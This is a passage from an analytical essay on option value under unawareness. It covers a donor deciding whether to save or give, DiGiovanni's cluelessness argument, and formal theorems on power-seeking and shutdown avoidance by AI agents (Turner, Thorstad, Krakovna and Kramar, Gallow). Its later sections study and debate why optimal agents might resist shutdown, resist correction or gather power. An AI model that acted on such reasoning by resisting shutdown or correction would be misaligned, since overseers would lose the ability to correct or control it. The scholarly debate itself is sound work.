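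Once the firm has signed, its staff have little reason to try new programs, so it may not notice that its estimate is out of date. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines a *steady state* as a situation in which an agent takes the best action given her beliefs, and the resulting evidence never gives her a reason to revise them. The paper's example is a tribe that performs a ritual every morning before dawn because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, which fits the belief. The tribe could learn that the ritual is unnecessary by skipping it once, but it believes that doing so would be a disastrous and irreversible mistake.

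### When discovery requires an irreversible step

In the cases so far, an agent could stay flexible and make discoveries at the same time. For the tribe, these goals conflict, because the caution that protects everything it values also prevents it from learning. Models of search tend to leave this conflict out. In the model by Halpern and his co-authors, the explore action never changes the agent's state. Rong's robot can test movements in simulation and so avoid the ones that would destroy it.

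In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that comes across unknown states while choosing from a fixed set of actions. It initially gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows. They prove that its average loss per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. But each round has a fixed length, after which the agent returns to its starting point, so a bad discovery can hurt it only until the round ends. They also assume that unknown states are mostly no better than the average known one, which is more pessimistic than premise 2.

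The guarantee for URMAX does not protect against irreversible mistakes either. It compares the agent with the best policy as judged from the worst possible starting state. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per turn and has a one-way door to a second room that gives 0.2. Even the best policy gets only 0.2 per turn if it starts in the second room, so an agent that goes through the door and gets 0.2 per turn forever still counts as acting nearly optimally.

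The philosopher L. A. Paul popularized the conflict with the example of someone deciding whether to have a child. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if a person can't know what it is like before having it and it may change what she cares about. Steele and Stefánsson analyse such choices as cases where the agent expects her awareness to grow.

She can keep both possibilities open by waiting, but waiting won't reveal what she is missing. The inequality for premise 4 assumed that a discovery is equally likely whichever choice the agent makes. If the chance is p₁ after the flexible choice and p₂ after the committed one, and the shares of discoveries she can still use are q₁ and q₂, flexibility is worth buying only when

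g × (p₁q₁ − p₂q₂) > c.

For discoveries about being a parent, p₁ is close to zero, so the left side can't be positive if the discoveries are good. She may discover other things while she waits, such as a career she hadn't thought of, and these can still justify a delay. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because after enough years she will no longer be able to have a child.

It may still be better for her not to take the step. Suppose she values life without children at 10 and the parts of parenthood she can describe at 9. The parts she can't describe will either add 4 or take away 4, with equal probability. If she could try parenthood and go back, she would end up with 13 half of the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 11.5, so she should try it. Because she can't go back, parenthood is worth 9 on average and she should decline. With these values, she should have a child only if the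 chance of a good surprise is above five in eight.

Paul would object that she has no basis for these numbers. She can't say how good something will be for her if she doesn't know what it is like, and it isn't clear whether the numbers should reflect what she cares about now or what she would care about as a parent. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become. The discovery would then be valuable in itself, which counts in favour of the irreversible choice.

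She might also ask other parents and count how many are glad they had children, much as the naturalist counts species. If seven in ten are glad, that seems to exceed the threshold of five in eight. But parenthood may have changed these parents' preferences, so she may learn from their answers how she would feel afterwards but not whether she should want that change now.

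## A donor who saves until she understands more

A donor has some money and can give it away now or save it until she knows more. She wants to do the most good for everyone, including people and animals who will live centuries from now. Nobody has seen how such an attempt turns out, so she has nobody to ask, whereas someone deciding whether to have a child can ask parents how it turned out for them.

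The case for saving closely follows the argument for flexibility. People who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered reasons to think an apparently helpful project was harmful, so the donor expects more such discoveries. She can use money for most of the projects she might then prefer. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, adds that such discoveries mainly weaken the case for plans that depend on a particular story about causes and effects, and do less to weaken the case for learning more and holding resources that one can redirect. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, call this strategy *capacity-building*, which also includes recruiting people with similar aims.

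In a 2025 sequence of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no justified preference between any two actions, and that saving is no exception. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, she must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh up all the consequences, would assign it the higher expected value.
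- If her picture of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no basis for expecting this of either action.
- Because of unawareness, her picture of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

The conclusion concerns only impartial reasons. She may still have good reason to keep her promises or look after her friends.

### Expected value with a range

DiGiovanni replaces expected value with *unawareness-inclusive expected value* (UEV), which is a set of numbers. The donor would calculate it for saving as follows:

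1. She lists the outcomes she can describe and adds a catch-all for the rest.
2. She breaks each of these down into more specific scenarios, which are still only rough sketches of how the world might go.
3. She gives each scenario a value. She then collects all the probability distributions over the scenarios that her evidence allows if she saves.
4. She works out the expected value under each distribution. The UEV is the set of results.

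She does the same for giving. Under a rule called *maximality*, saving is better only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. Suppose there are just two:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give now | 2 | −2 |
| Save | −5 | 7 |

Neither action is better under both, so they are unranked, like the undecided patient's two medicines. If someone offers to add 1 to whatever she saves, the second row becomes −4 and 8, and the actions are still unranked. DiGiovanni concludes that a weak reason for saving can't serve as a tie-breaker.

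She could average the columns, but she would need a reason for the weights she chose. She might also hope that the effects she is unaware of cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that each new effect she discovers should change her view of those still hidden, by an amount she can't determine, so she has no reason to assume they balance exactly. The possibilities that occur to her are also a biased sample, since people tend to think of the ones that interest them.

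DiGiovanni's own example is research on keeping AI systems under control. In one version, the research makes an AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely and a future run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. A future after a takeover is worth 0.7. If the human future is worth 2, the research does 0.0058 units of good, but if it is worth only 0.2, the research does 0.0122 units of harm. DiGiovanni thinks our idea of either future is too vague to rule out either figure.

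### Who will use the money

The case for saving tacitly assumes that whoever controls the money later will use it well by the donor's present standards. In Kreps's formula for menus, the diner orders in the evening by the same standards she used to value the menu in the morning, so an extra dish can't make her worse off, as it could if someone else ordered for her.

Suppose the donor expects a 60% chance that the later chooser will use the money for a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of a loss of 20. The option is then worth

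0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If spending the money on herself is worth 0, that is better than saving it. Saving would be worth 6 if she could be sure that the later chooser would leave the money alone in the bad cases. Without that assurance, saving is worth more than 0 only if the chance of good use is above two thirds. If her evidence allows any chance between 50% and 90%, the value of saving ranges from −5 to 7, as in the table above.

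The donor may have different values by the time she chooses, or the choice may fall to trustees of her fund who never shared her present values. Disagreement alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. If whoever chooses later drops her favourite cause after learning that it does harm, she should be pleased. A result should count as a loss only if she would regret it by her present values once she knew the facts. But she may find it hard to tell in advance whether the later chooser will have learned something or simply come to want something else, because arguments she is unaware of may change that person's mind.

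She could restrict what the fund may do. If restrictions reduced the gain to 8 and the loss to 10, saving would be worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8, so she would want her successor to have fewer options. But she can write the restrictions only in terms of causes she can describe today, and they may prevent the fund from acting on the discoveries she was saving for.

DiGiovanni accepts that savings and research could help the donor's successors find projects that look good to them, but asks whether this makes saving better from her current perspective. A defender of option value could say that well-resourced successors will be able to repair any damage. DiGiovanni answers that this reply fails if the damage has become irreversible by the time they know how to repair it, or if the people with the resources don't share the donor's values.

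The problem remains even if her values never change and thinking costs nothing. Suppose that further thought would lead her to a careful project, and that otherwise she would choose a bolder one:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful project, after further thought | 1 | 3 |
| Bold project, without it | −10 | 10 |

The careful project does good under both distributions, but it is not better than the bold one under both, so under maximality she has no reason to do the thinking.

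### What happens in the meantime

Holding money also has effects. Other donors may copy her and put off a gift that could have done good only this year. If she spends her evenings studying which projects are robust, she may end up attempting a worse one than she would have chosen otherwise. DiGiovanni concedes that these examples sound like nitpicking, but thinks they seem minor only because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend.

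DiGiovanni is more sceptical of building a movement or seeking political influence. "Power" covers many things, such as influence over governments and bargaining leverage, and a donor who gains one may lose another. A movement can also draw attention to a dangerous technology.

A commenter on Vinding's essay points out that money can achieve more later as technology improves, but that some of the people it could have helped will have died by then. If a donor's money will buy 25% more in a year and a tenth of the opportunities will be gone, she can do 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times as much by waiting. If three tenths will be gone, she can do only 0.875 times as much. She also can't count on progress that depends on someone paying for the work today. Vinding replies that opportunities aren't worth much to someone who doesn't know how to use them, which favours saving and research.

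### Whether learning is different

In *Announcing* (June 2026), Tremlett and Aldred invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument as entries in a competition on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. Some entrants distinguished exploring from intervening. An explorer doesn't need to know which future is best, can take small and reversible steps, and might learn something she would miss by doing nothing.

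This gives the donor a reason to expect discoveries, but she also needs to expect that someone will use them well. Even a small research project can have large effects if other people act on its results. And if she does nothing, she may still learn from other people's research.

*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning with simulated agents. A critic of the essay grants that an agent with enough time can do better by exploring first and then following the best strategy it has found than by sticking to what it knows. But the donor doesn't know how much time she has. If it could be either long or short, the two approaches may again be unranked. (The searching agent in Halpern and colleagues' model avoided this problem because it had an unlimited future.)

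Kirdan (2026), in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, finds it absurd that an altruist couldn't justify even basic learning, and thinks this conflicts with instrumental convergence. DiGiovanni's summary extends the argument for cluelessness to any very far-reaching value system, which suggests that an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might be clueless too. If so, it would have no justified preference for gathering resources either, although it might gather them anyway if it used a less demanding rule than maximality.

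Kirdan also admits that information can make imprecise beliefs less precise, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose the donor is sure that a coin is fair and has no idea whether some unrelated theory is true. A reliable friend then tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if the theory is true. Her probability of heads was one half, but now it could be anything, because it has to match her probability for the theory.

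Waiting may still help eventually. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, DiGiovanni said that we are clueless mostly because nobody has yet developed the theory we need. With far more evidence and better theory, people might be able to rank some actions. The donor would still need reason to think that her savings will help bring this about, or that someone will spend them well afterwards.

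### Degrees of justification

Vinding offers the best defence of saving by rejecting maximality as the only test. Under maximality, a single dissenting distribution can block a ranking however strongly the others favour one action. An action worth anywhere between a tiny loss and a gain of a million would be unranked against doing nothing. Vinding proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree, and gives a simple measure for cases where neither wins under every distribution:

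(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (sum of the two half-widths).

For the donor, saving has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 6, and giving has a midpoint of 0 and a half-width of 2, so saving is better to degree 1/8. The bonus of 1 that made no difference under maximality would raise this to 1/4.

The result depends on where the ranges end. If the chance of good use could be as low as 40%, saving would range from −8 to 7 and giving would be slightly better. DiGiovanni objects that the ends of such ranges are too vague for us even to say which midpoint is higher. Vinding replies that the case for capacity-building is stronger than the case against it, partly because its value lies in letting us act on things we are not yet aware of. But this again assumes that whoever chooses later will act well.

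One of the competition's judges pointed out another problem, which is that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the ranking. Vinding illustrates this with four distributions:

| | Expected values | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to each action. Vinding thinks it debatable whether the reversal is a defect. It seems a serious one for the donor, because her choice between giving and saving could depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither option would affect. But Vinding doesn't insist on this measure, and another graded rule might avoid the problem.

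Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Elliott Thornley won the competition with an essay that keeps imprecise values but uses them to rule out some actions. Suppose a badly run fund is worth −3 under the donor's first distribution and 1 under the second. Maximality leaves it unranked against both giving and saving. But tossing a coin between giving and saving is worth −1.5 and 2.5, which is better than the fund under both distributions, so she has a reason not to choose the fund. The method can't rule out giving or saving, because each is the best action under one distribution.

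### Setting some effects aside

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026) rejects DiGiovanni's first premise. Its example is a £1,000 gift to an effective anti-malaria charity. There is good evidence that such gifts save children's lives, which remains a strong reason to give even if nobody can work out the total effect on the world. A commenter objects that one could group the effects differently. The rescued children will probably eat meat, so one could instead start with the harm to those animals and set aside everything else, including the benefit to the children.

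*Bracketing* makes the idea of setting effects aside more precise. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed two versions in 2025. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a competition entry written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially (2026), compares them using a case with three people and two possible states, where the agent has no idea how likely either state is.

| | Welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3 in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 |
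|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Action B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Person 1 is better off under A in both states. Person 2 does better under A only if state 1 has a probability above two thirds, and person 3 only if that probability is below one third. *Bottom-up* bracketing considers each person separately and sets aside persons 2 and 3, because the agent can't say which action is better for them. Only person 1 remains, so it recommends A. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the agent can compare the total. Here the largest group is all three people, who together get 20 under B and 11 under A in either state, so it recommends B.

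*Impartial Partially* defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individuals and that only person 1 has a complaint about either choice. A judge replied that we could invent the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 under B, and that A would certainly be worse for Twiggy. The top-down version also seems a better fit for a donor who wants to do the most good, since she knows B produces more.

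Both replies tend to favour giving over saving. The evidence that a gift will prevent malaria is much stronger than the evidence that the donor will find a better use for her savings, and she may be unable to name anyone for whom saving is clearly better. DiGiovanni agrees that an altruist who accepts bracketing should arguably focus on near-term causes.

But her choice may also affect who is born, so some happy people might exist only if she gives, and others only if she saves. If each of them counts in favour of the action that leads to their birth, she has to compare two huge groups and may be clueless again. Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition drew 76 essays, and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Clifton, did not significantly change their minds.

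## An agent in a maze with a shutdown state

The donor couldn't tell whether more money or influence would serve her aims, because she couldn't list the consequences of having it. In a small artificial world, we can list all the consequences and calculate how much extra options help. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this with Markov decision processes, the model of repeated choice that Halpern and his co-authors adapted for agents unaware of some of their actions. Unlike those agents, the agent here knows every state, every action and where each action leads.

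Their main example is a small maze. The agent starts in a hallway with three exits and can never return to it.

- One exit leads to a *shutdown state*, where the agent stays for good.
- Another leads to the left room, which has a lower and an upper spot. The agent can stay in the lower spot as long as it likes, but after one step in the upper spot it has to go back down.
- The last leads to the right room, which also has two spots. The agent can stay in either and move between them.

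A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number. At each step the agent receives its current state's number as a reward. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent is more patient when γ is closer to 1.

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take a probability distribution over reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from s under each one, and average the results:

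POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the discounted total reward that the best policy earns from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

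Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient.

| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | collect the same reward forever | 1/2 |
| Left room | stay in the lower spot, or visit the upper one every other step | 7/12 |
| Right room | stay in the better of two spots | 2/3 |

One random number averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3. In the left room, the agent can get the better of two only every other step.

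These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If every goal under consideration rewarded only being switched off, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. The theorems therefore use a comparison that doesn't require picking one distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. If the eight states of the maze all have different rewards, there are 40,320 arrangements. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for most reward functions if, whatever the initial rewards, it is true under at least as many arrangements as its opposite. The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, of which a single reward function is the simplest case.

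Swapping each spot on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every reward function that favours the left room into one that favours the right. But some reward functions favour the right room both before and after the swap. This happens when only the two upper spots carry a reward, because the agent can stay in the upper spot only in the right room.

The two theorems generalise this argument:

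- **States with more options have more power.** Suppose that everything the agent could do from one state is also possible from another, once we relabel the places it would visit. Then the second state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate.
- **Preserving options tends to be optimal.** Suppose that two actions lead into regions the agent can't reach in any other way, and that the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second. Then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, again for most distributions and at every discount rate.

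With independent random rewards, a very patient agent does best by going right for 47% of reward functions, by going left for 29% and by shutting down for 24%. An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose each of these for a third of reward functions, because the extra options lie beyond the first step.

Agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future also tend not to end up in any particular state they could stay in forever, as long as there are other such states. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

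### Three end states against one

Suppose an agent reaches a fork with three end states one way and one the other, and it cares only about where it ends up. If each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the side with three end states has a 3/4 probability of containing the best one. With n end states on one side and one on the other, that probability is n/(n + 1).

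Counting arrangements gives the same answer without using probabilities. If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and the 10 is on the larger side in 18 of them. Treating 18 out of 24 as a 75% chance requires assuming that all the arrangements are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others.

It also matters that the rewards are independent, because if the three states on the larger side always had equal rewards, that side would win only half the time.

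The fork also leaves out premise 4 of the argument for flexibility, because going to the larger side carries no penalty. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and going to the larger side carries a penalty of 0.1. The share of reward functions that favour that side then falls from 75% to 65%. With a penalty of 0.3 it falls to 45%, so most reward functions favour the side with fewer options.

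### The diner's formula again

Kreps's formula adds up the value of the best dish for each possible taste, and with finitely many reward functions POWER has the same form:

POWER(s) = Σ over R of P(R) × max over paths from s of (average reward of the path under R)

Reward functions take the place of tastes, and the paths the agent could follow take the place of dishes. Kreps's u(x, s) includes the probability of each taste, whereas here the probability of each reward function is written separately as P(R). With infinitely many reward functions, an integral replaces the sum.

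The similarity explains why POWER is better than a count of options. Switching back and forth between the two spots in the right room adds nothing to the agent's POWER because it never beats staying in the better spot, just as the soup adds nothing for a diner who would never order it. Each extra option also adds less than the one before. With uniform rewards, a second end state raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, but the hundredth end state raises it by only about 0.0001.

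Unlike the diner, who averages over her own future tastes, the agent in the maze knows its reward function from the start, so only an observer has a reason to average over reward functions. If shutdown best serves the agent's goal, the agent will enter the shutdown state, however little POWER it has afterwards. POWER can also mislead an observer who uses it to predict the agent's choice. Turner and colleagues construct a fork where the path that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only one third.

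### Three kinds of ignorance

The same formula can therefore serve different purposes, depending on who is ignorant of what.

| Who is ignorant of what | Example | What POWER then provides |
|---|---|---|
| An observer doesn't know the agent's goal | the maze | a forecast of what the agent will do |
| An agent doesn't know what it will want | the diner | a reason for the agent to keep options open |
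| An agent can't describe some of its options | the phone buyer | nothing, until someone estimates what the agent will discover |

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern the observer, whereas *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. An assistant starts work, and a person reveals its goal later. Until then, its best policy maximises the sum of the reward it expects to collect while waiting and its discounted expected POWER at the moment it learns the goal. If every state looks equally rewarding on average, only the second term matters. Similarly, a taxi driver between customers does well to wait close to all the likely pick-ups.

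If the assistant had to leave the hallway of the maze before learning its goal, it should always go right. An agent that already knew its goal would go right only 47% of the time. That figure reflects an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, whereas the assistant is itself uncertain and so has a reason to go right. Acting on that reason may mean little more than leaving things alone, such as not pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. But the paper warns that an assistant that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it.

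Extending the formula to options that the agent can't describe requires adding three quantities from the inequality for premise 4, namely the chance of a discovery (p), the gain from it (g) and the chance that the agent could still use it (q). An appendix by Turner and colleagues shows how much these quantities matter. In its example, an agent can go left, where two end states are easy to find, or right, where there are three end states. On the right, almost every action leads to the same end state, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent with full knowledge has more POWER on the right, but an agent that doesn't know how to reach the two hidden end states can do more on the left. The appendix therefore defines a version of POWER based on the best policies the agent knows.

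That agent's map shows the hidden states. Suppose instead that the agent has never thought of them, but suspects that the right side has two more end states than it knows of. It has to choose a side before it learns its goal, and the rewards are again uniform. The left is worth 2/3 and the right is worth 1/2 + q/4, where q is now the probability that the two extra states exist and the agent finds them in time. It should go right only if q is above 2/3.

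If the agent already knows its goal, it may have no reason to go right. Suppose the best state on the left gives it 0.9 and the known state on the right gives it 0.4. Even if it were sure to find two more states on the right, that side would be worth only 0.69 on average.

Rearranging rewards can't supply q, because it only moves rewards among the states already listed. Someone has to give a separate reason to expect more discoveries on one side than on the other. For shutdown the reason is obvious, since an agent that is off discovers nothing. An agent that expects useful discoveries therefore has some reason to stay on, but the strength of that reason depends on premises 2 and 4, which the theorems don't address.

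### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether such theorems support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom concludes that many agents will pursue the same means, but to justify the fear, they would also have to pursue power far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

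Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and nobody has shown that an agent that avoids shutdown would also disempower people. If a system were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorems would help explain why people might be unable to switch it off, but not why it was trying. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but Thorstad points out that those goals could be harmless, such as saving the whales.

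One might argue that self-preservation leads to catastrophe because an agent needs as many resources as possible to preserve its options. Thorstad, citing Dmitri Gallow, replies that disempowering people might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several final goals, and that a catastrophe would ruin many of them. To get from self-preservation to catastrophe, one has to assume that the agent gives little or no weight to human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh it.

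Defenders can answer part of this by modelling more than one agent. Stavrianos began to extend the definition of POWER to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. It need not be scarce in games where all players receive the same payoff. How far an agent's gains come at people's expense therefore depends on how opposed their goals are, and Thorstad wants defenders to justify their assumption about this. The agent's opportunities also matter. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that convergence is more informative about agents that could gain near-absolute power.

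Defenders can also settle for the weaker conclusion that an agent which prevents people from switching it off has already taken some control from them, whatever it does next. That would be a serious problem, though it falls well short of the permanent disempowerment Thorstad discusses.

### Dreamland

In its second objection, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replaces the shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of both rooms, the second theorem implies that, for most distributions, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room. In the simple fork, if Dreamland had 97 end states and the rest of the world had three, entering Dreamland would be optimal for 97% of reward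 functions, assuming independent rewards.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would go and count sheep, in which case the threat has an easy technical fix. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

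The second answer seems right, but defenders could still count only differences that a goal might plausibly depend on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does something similar for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by attaching rewards to the items a player has collected. A player who stays in the first room can end up with a key or with nothing, while one who explores three more rooms can also get a sword. Being switched off and counting sheep would each offer very few such differences, while the outside world would offer many. This fixes the count, but the argument now relies on a claim about what trained agents care about, which the mathematics can't establish.

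### Goals the agent could have had

The third objection is the most damaging. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, the two spots in the left room at 2, the two in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down, even though it would go elsewhere under most rearrangements of these numbers.

The rearrangements are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange these values, 18 give the highest value to one of the three crimes, as in the fork with three end states against one. Nobody would conclude from this that the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Thorstad (2024),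 in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related objection that the theorems leave out the choices of designers, who try to select good reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be altered in n distinct ways to produce a setting that leads elsewhere, then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. They speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. For example, no reward based on items can redirect the learning algorithm DQN beyond the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, while a stronger algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore the rest of the level. The theorem answers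 the criticism that real systems are never optimal, but it still counts settings as if nobody had chosen among them.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to answering Thorstad. They consider only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Several very different goals can fit the same training. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

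Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for states it never visited in training did not affect its behaviour there, so we can rearrange them and still have a goal that fits that behaviour. In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If it is patient enough and can reach n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each set of rearrangements lead it to avoid shutdown. With n = 3, this minimum is three in four, as in the fork.

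Krakovna and Kramar's result depends mostly on two of the simplifying assumptions they list. The first is that the agent can't reach any state it saw in training from the new situation. This makes the situation so unfamiliar that nothing in training directly constrains the relevant rewards. The second is that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the agent's training, which is close to what Thorstad denies. A person brought up to be kind usually remains kind in a foreign country, although many worse sets of values would also fit everything they did at home.

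Turner now rejects this way of predicting what training produces. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) used the theorems to argue that a very intelligent system would probably resist correction. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes both power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Almost all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers on new ones, so by a counting argument the network should have failed, yet it learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. Training evidently favours some of the functions that fit over others, and counting them doesn't reveal which. The essay excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents, however, and in the comments Turner agrees that long training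 of that kind could be a very bad idea.

Another way to answer the objection is to reason from a particular agent's preferences instead of counting. Thorstad restates a theorem of this kind by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it or leave it alone. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press. This predicts a given agent's behaviour if we know its preferences. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it interfered with the button, so designers could try to build an agent that also cares about whether it interfered. Thorstad compares this with a dog that prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

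## A machine whose desires are drawn at random

Turner and colleagues count the ways of rearranging a goal without assuming how likely each one is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assigns probabilities to the goals themselves and asks what the agent would then probably do. The agent is Sia, a superintelligent machine whose desires we know nothing about. She might want to calculate the digits of π or put the Nike logo on the moon. Gallow concedes that training may make some desires more likely than others, which is close to Thorstad's complaint about the counting theorems. The paper sets aside the effect of training to see whether Bostrom's fears would be justified even if the desires were random.

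A *world* here is a complete way for history to go. Sia's desires assign each world a number, which is higher the better that world would satisfy her. Gallow calls her desires *randomly sampled* if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well on average.
- Each world is as likely to beat that average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
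- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

A world includes Sia's own actions, so two different acts never lead to the same world. This means she can care about what she does as well as the results. She picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Gallow proves that under these conditions any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. If Sia can either hoard money or dance the Macarena, each act has a 50% chance of being chosen. With more acts available, an act must be better than all the others to be chosen, so in a one-off decision no act has more than a 50% chance. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, so with three acts, each has a chance between 25% and 50%.

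### Leaving less to chance

Gallow then assumes that the numbers all come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of two worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of A is a single random number, while those of B and C are each an average of two, which varies less. A is therefore more likely than B or C to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards. She chooses A with a probability of 37%, and B and C with 32% each. If B and C could each lead to a hundred equally likely worlds, the probability of her choosing A would rise to 48%.

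In general, the spread of our estimate of an act's expected utility is proportional to

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This is 1 for A and 0.71 for B. The higher it is, the less the act leaves to chance and the likelier Sia is to choose it.

Gallow doubts that this bias favours much on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if she is a disruptive agent.

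### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The second bias does appear on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires, after which she would choose a. She can reach three worlds, and if their values come from the same distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of being the best. Two of them require her to keep her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3.

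*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. But Sia decides while she still has her old desires. If those desires make her prefer b, she can see that she would lose b by changing them. The objection succeeds only if she may rationally ignore that loss.

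The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees one of five prizes each day and can take it or wait. Taking a prize ends the game, and she has to take the last one if she gets that far. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. The arithmetic is the same as for the fork in the maze.

The first and third biases can pull in opposite directions. Suppose Sia faces two doors:

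- Behind the first door are two buttons, each leading to a known world.
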